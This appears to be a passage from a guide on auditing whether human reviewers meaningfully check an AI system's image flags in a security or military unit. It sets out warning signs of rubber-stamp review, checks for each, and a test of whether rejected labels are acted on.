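| Reviewers reject 2% of flags, though an audit found 20% wrong | Look again at a sample of approved flags, because the reviewers can be catching at most one error in ten | The audit covered harder terrain |
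| Most reviews take two seconds | Time a skilled viewer on the same images without the software | The flags are easy, such as tanks on a bare road |
| Reviews get shorter as the queue grows | Compare the share of planted errors caught in busy and quiet hours | Reviewers clear the easy flags first |
| First readings always match the software's label | Check whether people could see the label before typing | The software is very accurate in this area |
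| The reasons for rejection are blank or identical | Open the images behind them | One fault, such as haystacks, causes most errors |
| Nobody calls "hold" or reports a near miss | Ask junior staff in private | It was a quiet month |

*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) points out that a high rejection rate doesn't prove good oversight, so reviewers of the process have to read individual cases as well as count them. It also notes that people may not file formal complaints because they don't know the procedure or fear the consequences, so a unit shouldn't take a lack of complaints as a sign that all is well.

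The last check is whether rejecting a label changes anything. The unit can take its ten most recent rejections and trace what happened after each one. If the label stayed on the map, or a patrol went to the house without hearing about the doubt, the unit ignored a reviewer who did the job correctly.
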